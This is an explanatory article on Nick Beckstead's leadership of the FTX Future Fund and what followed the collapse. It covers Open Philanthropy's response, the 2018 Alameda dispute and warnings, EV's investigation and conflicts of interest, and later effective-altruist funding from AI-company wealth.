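FTX was only part of the reason for the change. Open Philanthropy's assets had lost almost half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and more people were working on longtermist projects and asking for money. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, identifies a separate effect of the fund's collapse. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars, and Berger says this expectation was very wrong in hindsight. Without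 the fund, expected future funding for work on global catastrophic risks fell by more than half.

Open Philanthropy generally assumes that each doubling of the money in a field does about the same amount of good. On that assumption, halving the money makes the next dollar twice as useful, because the best unfunded projects are now better. This gave Open Philanthropy a reason to demand more from each grant and to spend more overall. It kept the higher standard and aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. But that spending did not increase much in 2023, when the organisation mostly hired more staff.

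Berger also thought that FTX's promises had made Open Philanthropy less careful. His example was its grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford that EV bought. The request came when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. Open Philanthropy later decided that the venue did not meet its new standard and asked EV to sell it.

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or longtermist community building. Grantees could apply if they had not received all their money, or if they had but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or customers. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, staff warned that they would apply their usual standard, which was now higher, and might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants, though they would take the benefits of stability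 into account.

One commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee grantees against clawback, which might cost little and spare many people worry. Staff did not expect to offer this. Another commenter explained that insurance can make a lawsuit more likely. An estate might not bother to sue a student with no savings, but would have more reason to sue if a rich foundation had agreed to pay.

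The published figures cover only part of what the programme paid out. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions, while organisations received separate grants. One of these was Open Philanthropy's grant of $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise to cases they have not seen in training.

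The annual reviews do not give a total for the programme. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reports that Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022. The 2023 figure was over $750 million. These totals include global health and farm animal welfare, so they do not show how much of the Future Fund's giving Open Philanthropy replaced.

### Beckstead since the collapse

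Beckstead has said little in public about FTX since the resignation letter and his note to entrants in the AI Worldview Prize. He did not respond when Howcroft tried to reach him for her April 2023 article on stranded grantees. Neither did Aschenbrenner, Ramakrishnan or MacAskill, and Balwit declined to comment.

He remained on the boards of both EV charities for another nine months but was recused from all matters related to FTX's collapse. He stepped down on 23 August 2023, less than four months before EV announced its settlement with the estate.

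The boards explained his departure in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*. They wrote that over time it had become clear that his recusal made it hard for him to contribute enough. The recusal covered many decisions that were not directly about FTX but for which FTX's effects on EV were important context. Beckstead gave the same reason in his own statement, which did not discuss his work for Bankman-Fried. He added that the situation might not change for a while and that he was very proud of what EV's projects had accomplished.

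Most of the replies thanked him warmly, but one commenter asked why he had taken so long to leave. The recusal had begun in November 2022, and nothing in the announcement suggested that it had recently widened. The commenter considered the months since then the most critical in the movement's history and thought EV should have made replacing trustees who could not take part in major decisions one of its first steps. Toby Ord, another trustee, replied that he too had been recused from a lot of board work since November.

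The boards gave a good reason for Beckstead to leave, but it does not explain the delay. The commenter guessed that EV may have struggled to find new trustees it could trust, which is plausible for a charity facing a large claim from a bankruptcy estate, but the boards did not say this. They could also have expected the recusals to last, since the bankruptcy was always likely to take years.

Beckstead has since returned to AI safety, this time in policy. He says he worked as a consultant on AI safety and governance and as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, but he doesn't give dates for these jobs. The Center had also received FTX money, $6.5 million according to Nover's *Hard Numbers*. In October 2023, FTX's new management told the bankruptcy court that the Center had rejected its requests for information about the payments, PYMNTS reported in *FTX Seeks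 Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

By February 2025 Beckstead was leading the Secure AI Project, which he co-founded. As its chief executive, he develops and advocates policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI.

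## What was known about Bankman-Fried and how the move is judged

About half of Bankman-Fried's staff at Alameda quit in a dispute more than three years before Beckstead took the job. Much of the argument about the move concerns what Beckstead had heard about the dispute and what he should have concluded from it by late 2021.

### The 2018 dispute

Bankman-Fried started Alameda in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Nearly everyone who joined early came from the effective altruism movement, and the founders planned to give half the profits to its causes. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

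In early April 2018 four managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive and threatened to quit if he refused. He turned them down the next day. All four resigned, as did about half of the 30 employees.

TIME's reporters saw a document the managers had prepared for the meeting. In it, the managers accused Bankman-Fried of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. They wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They also believed he had broken an agreement that would have left him with 40% of the firm, and two unnamed people said he had registered himself as its only owner. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said on the record that the firm had no clear account of its trades and did not know how much money it had.

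People left Alameda for different reasons. Ben West, who took part in the buyout attempt, commented under MacAskill's 2024 reflections that he had thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings. West also recalled that Alameda made less money than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin. Another commenter, Elizabeth, described the split as an ethical dispute over Bankman-Fried's refusal to tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. West checked the agenda for the confrontation and did not find that complaint.

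### Who heard the warnings

According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. Mac Aulay reportedly raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his full control of the company despite his promises, and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. TIME relied on documents from the period and interviews with seven people, most of them unnamed. Four people who knew of the warnings described them.

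The published evidence of warnings is stronger for MacAskill than for Beckstead. TIME reports that at least three people cautioned MacAskill and refers to emails its reporters had seen. It quotes no email to or from Beckstead, and no named witness to a conversation with him. One unnamed senior member of the movement said both men had "significant amounts of evidence that Sam was not ethically good", but had only heard about the warnings afterwards. If the report is right, Karnofsky had heard similar warnings. It is not known whether he and Beckstead discussed them when Beckstead left Open Philanthropy.

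TIME reported that nobody had accused the movement's leaders of a crime. The people who raised concerns about Bankman-Fried had not reported specific criminal acts, and they said they could not have foreseen a fraud on that scale. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, so it could not have been reported in April 2018.

Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported that in 2018 CEA's trustees discussed allegations of unethical business practices by Bankman-Fried and took no action. This account comes from one unnamed person, and Semafor did not say which trustees took part.

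Beckstead was probably one of the trustees at the time. Toby Ord wrote in a comment on *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* that he, Beckstead and MacAskill were the founding trustees of the British charity. Another commenter used archived web pages to name MacAskill, Ord and "likely" Beckstead as trustees for the period, but could not rule out that Hilary Greaves had replaced Beckstead. Beckstead was a trustee in 2017, and one farewell message thanked him for eleven years on the boards, which would include 2018. Even if he was a trustee, he may have missed the discussion.

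Accounts of Bankman-Fried's departure from CEA's American board also differ. TIME saw emails from late 2018 in which senior figures debated whether he should stay, and one wrote that MacAskill had dismissed their concerns as "rumor". MacAskill says he asked the investor closest to the Alameda dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave, and the investor saw no need. He says Bankman-Fried stepped down in mid-2019 because he was busy and CEA was reforming the board. He adds that a CEA employee had suggested the change, partly because CEA by then employed unhappy former Alameda staff.

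### What EV's investigation covered

Beckstead and MacAskill both declined to answer TIME's questions, citing an outside investigation. EV had hired the law firm Mintz shortly after the collapse to examine its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years in the federal prosecutors' office that later brought the case against Bankman-Fried. Halperin (2023) wrote that his team reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud. He noted that three FTX and Alameda executives who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

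The finding covers EV's trustees, including Beckstead. The executives' testimony makes it more convincing, because they were cooperating with prosecutors and had good reason to name anyone else involved.

But the published result covers only that question. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, declined to release more because doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privileges. He accepted that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern". EV has not published findings on whether its trustees received the 2018 warnings, how they responded, or what they checked before accepting FTX's money. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from EV's American board in April 2023 over disagreements about its approach, later called for an external investigation with public results.

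### How the dispute looked by 2021

In April 2024, MacAskill said he had heard about the dispute only afterwards, from people who described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and always wanting to double down. They also expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX succeeded and attracted well-known investors, he said, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

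After the collapse, several of the people who had left told him they had thought the same. One former employee wrote in 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat". During 2022, people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or kept a large part of their savings on FTX. The main investor in the dispute had also kept a smaller investment in Alameda.

A commenter called huw thought this evidence was worthless, because people had a financial reason to stay on good terms with FTX. That objection is reasonable for the evidence from grantees and regrantors, but weaker for people who trusted FTX with their own savings.

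A bigger problem is that the complaints MacAskill lists are about management and risk, while TIME's sources say they also complained about dishonesty. Another commenter asked him to explain the difference, but he did not reply in the thread. Alameda's profits showed that those who predicted its failure were wrong, but were much weaker evidence that Bankman-Fried was honest with investors.

MacAskill was speaking only for himself, so his account cannot show how Beckstead reasoned. An anonymous Forum user, AnotherAnonymousFTXAccount, thought Beckstead's reasoning mattered more. The user believed the key decisions came around October 2021, before the foundation's relaunch and months before MacAskill had a public role. They asked MacAskill what checks Beckstead had made, what he had told MacAskill about them, and whether anyone on the team had asked if FTX had a board.

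Nobody has answered publicly. The user called Beckstead's checks "presumably defective", but Beckstead may have made serious checks and received false information. The user acknowledged that Beckstead might face legal risks in discussing his checks.

### Fraud and safeguards

Beckstead probably could not have detected the fraud. Professional investors with better access to the company missed it. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3% chance of defaulting on any customer funds that year. In November 2021, the month Beckstead started, an unusually worried Forum user named Jonas V estimated a 10% annual risk that customers would lose money. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments, and he later lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

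His estimate is a much better argument for safeguards. A 10% annual risk adds up to about 41% over five years, and Bankman-Fried was planning to give for many years. Jonas V had also warned that FTX was spending dollars recklessly, including to prop up the price of its own tokens. He told all this to one person, who later remembered little of it. There is no evidence that his concerns reached Beckstead.

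Other risks were easier to see. *How could we have avoided this*, a Forum discussion from after the collapse, lists the departures from Alameda and the very large share of the movement's wealth that Bankman-Fried held. Anyone running his foundation had to plan for him losing that wealth, whatever they thought of his character.

As a new chief executive, Beckstead could have asked who sat on FTX's board, who its finance chief was and who managed its risks. MacAskill now thinks it would have helped a lot to know how badly FTX was governed, with no functional board, risk department or chief financial officer. Bankman-Fried might have lied about this too, but Beckstead could have checked a list of directors more easily than the state of customers' accounts.

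Beckstead could also have asked for several years' money in advance. That would have protected grantees from a crash in cryptocurrency prices but not from the fraud, because the bankruptcy estate could have claimed that money too. It would have been easier to warn grantees clearly not to spend money before it arrived. Some EV projects spent money the foundation had promised but not yet paid. Beckstead may have sought some of these protections and failed to get them. If so, he still had to decide whether to take the job.

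The best argument for taking the job is that Bankman-Fried planned to give away enormous sums whoever ran his foundation. Beckstead had years of experience with this kind of grant, and a less experienced person might have spent the money worse. The fraud had begun long before he arrived, and his refusal would probably not have stopped it.

His defenders can also point to the investors whom Bankman-Fried deceived. But the investors' confidence was a poor reason to do without safeguards. A venture capital firm expects some of its companies to fail completely and can absorb the losses, unlike a movement that expects one person to provide much of its future funding.

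Whether Beckstead lent Bankman-Fried his reputation is a separate question from the quality of the grants. In *Should EVF consider appointing new board members*, a 2023 Forum discussion, one commenter argued that Beckstead's and MacAskill's standing in the movement had been critical to a fund that carried FTX's name. The commenter noted that Dustin Moskovitz had not named Open Philanthropy after Asana, his software company. MacAskill told Greenberg that he had thought it a bad idea to tie a foundation to a company, especially a cryptocurrency company, but that Bankman-Fried had been very keen on the name "FTX Foundation".

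Another commenter replied that nobody had identified anything Beckstead did to make Bankman-Fried the face of the movement. The best-known endorsements came from MacAskill, who vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk in 2022. Still, Beckstead lent the fund credibility just by running it, because people who knew his record at Open Philanthropy had some reason to assume that he had looked carefully at his new employer.

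Commenters in the same discussion also complained that some grants had reached recipients through other companies instead of the foundation. One thought the fund's leaders should have insisted on paying every grant themselves. Another thought there were probably good tax reasons for the arrangement, and that nobody would have had cause to investigate each company at the time.

### Conflicts of interest

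Beckstead ran the foundation while he sat on the boards of charities that it funded. TIME counts $13.9 million in Future Fund grants to CEA, which was part of EV. His conflict of interest probably involved more money than that, because EV was also hosting Longview by November 2022, and TIME puts the grants to Longview at $17.9 million. EV's two charities received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022 and later repaid that sum. This is probably the best estimate of how much went to charities Beckstead helped govern.

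TIME's total of $33 million covers grants to organizations connected to MacAskill. It includes the grants to CEA and Longview and $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. MacAskill was a trustee of CEA's British parent, but at Longview and the institute he served on advisory boards, chairing the institute's. At least $15 million of Longview's money was meant for grants to others. TIME does not report that Beckstead or MacAskill profited from these grants.

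The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which concerned the British charity, is the main official evidence on how EV handled these conflicts. The Commission found that the two trustees' FTX roles caused a "lack of clarity" about which organisation they were acting for at any given time. EV had written rules on conflicts but gave trustees no formal training in them, and until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. But the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the foundation's money went unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

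This is reassuring about the British charity, but most of EV's FTX money seems to have gone to the American one. The Commission also did not examine how the Future Fund chose its grants. No published record shows who approved the CEA and Longview grants or whether Beckstead and MacAskill recused themselves. If both had, only two or three members of the team would have been left to decide.

The recusals after the collapse are better documented. Beckstead and MacAskill both recused themselves from FTX-related decisions at EV. A member of the American board wrote in the *Should EVF consider appointing new board members* discussion that the board would wait for Mintz's results before deciding whether to remove anyone over FTX.

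Some commenters thought Beckstead and MacAskill should both leave immediately. One argued that trustees needed the community's trust, and that even a 20% chance of catastrophically bad judgement was too high for a board member. Another commenter thought it unfair to remove people because others now considered them tainted, when nobody had shown what they had done wrong. A third thought Beckstead had done an okay job and objected to people treating him and MacAskill as if they had made the same choices.

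One commenter suggested a formal leave of absence, which would not have implied misconduct. That seems a sensible compromise, but the commenter acknowledged that EV's British board had only five members and would have struggled to do without two of them in a crisis.

### Donor checks and dependence on donors

Well before FTX failed, CEA had promised to check its donors more carefully. American prosecutors charged one donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, with failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering. In February 2021 CEA announced that an outside firm would research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. EV has not published what those checks found about Bankman-Fried.

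Standard outside checks may have found nothing, since they rely heavily on court cases and published reports. But Jason, a commenter on MacAskill's post, pointed out that a charity should not rely on them when people have brought it credible information directly. If Semafor's source is right, CEA's trustees had received such information by 2018. EV has since started checking everyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000, and it now gives more weight to a donor's character.

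The lessons MacAskill draws are mostly about trust and the separation of roles. He thinks he was too quick to assume that people who seemed committed to the movement were honest. He also regrets being an EV trustee, an adviser to the Future Fund and the movement's best-known advocate at the same time, because after the collapse each role interfered with the others. He wishes he had started building a larger board in 2017 or 2018 and then left it. A similar overlap of roles led to Beckstead's recusals at EV.

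Reliance on a few donors has been harder to fix. *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* recommended recruiting more very rich donors so that the movement would depend less on each one, but also warned that relying on any such donor is risky while their wealth is tied up in a few companies.

By 2026 the money had returned. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, said his organisation took "a hit from FTX" but had "more than recovered", according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, described a movement that was still recovering from FTX but stood to receive far more from AI companies' stock market listings than Bankman-Fried ever gave.

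Much of that money could come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, as The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes.

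A listed company must publish audited accounts, which FTX did not have to do, and seven founders are less likely to all change their minds than a single founder is. But until the founders sell their shares, a fall in the company's share price would reduce the wealth of all seven at once, so having more donors provides little protection against that risk.

The 2026 Forum essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises a different concern. The movement made AI safety a priority, which led some of its members to join AI companies, where they became rich. Their donations now support organisations that evaluate and oversee those companies. Donors and charities can ask whether such an organisation is cost-effective, but they may not notice if the donors' financial interests have influenced what they count as good work. Background checks on donors would not catch this, because it could happen even with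 honestly earned money.
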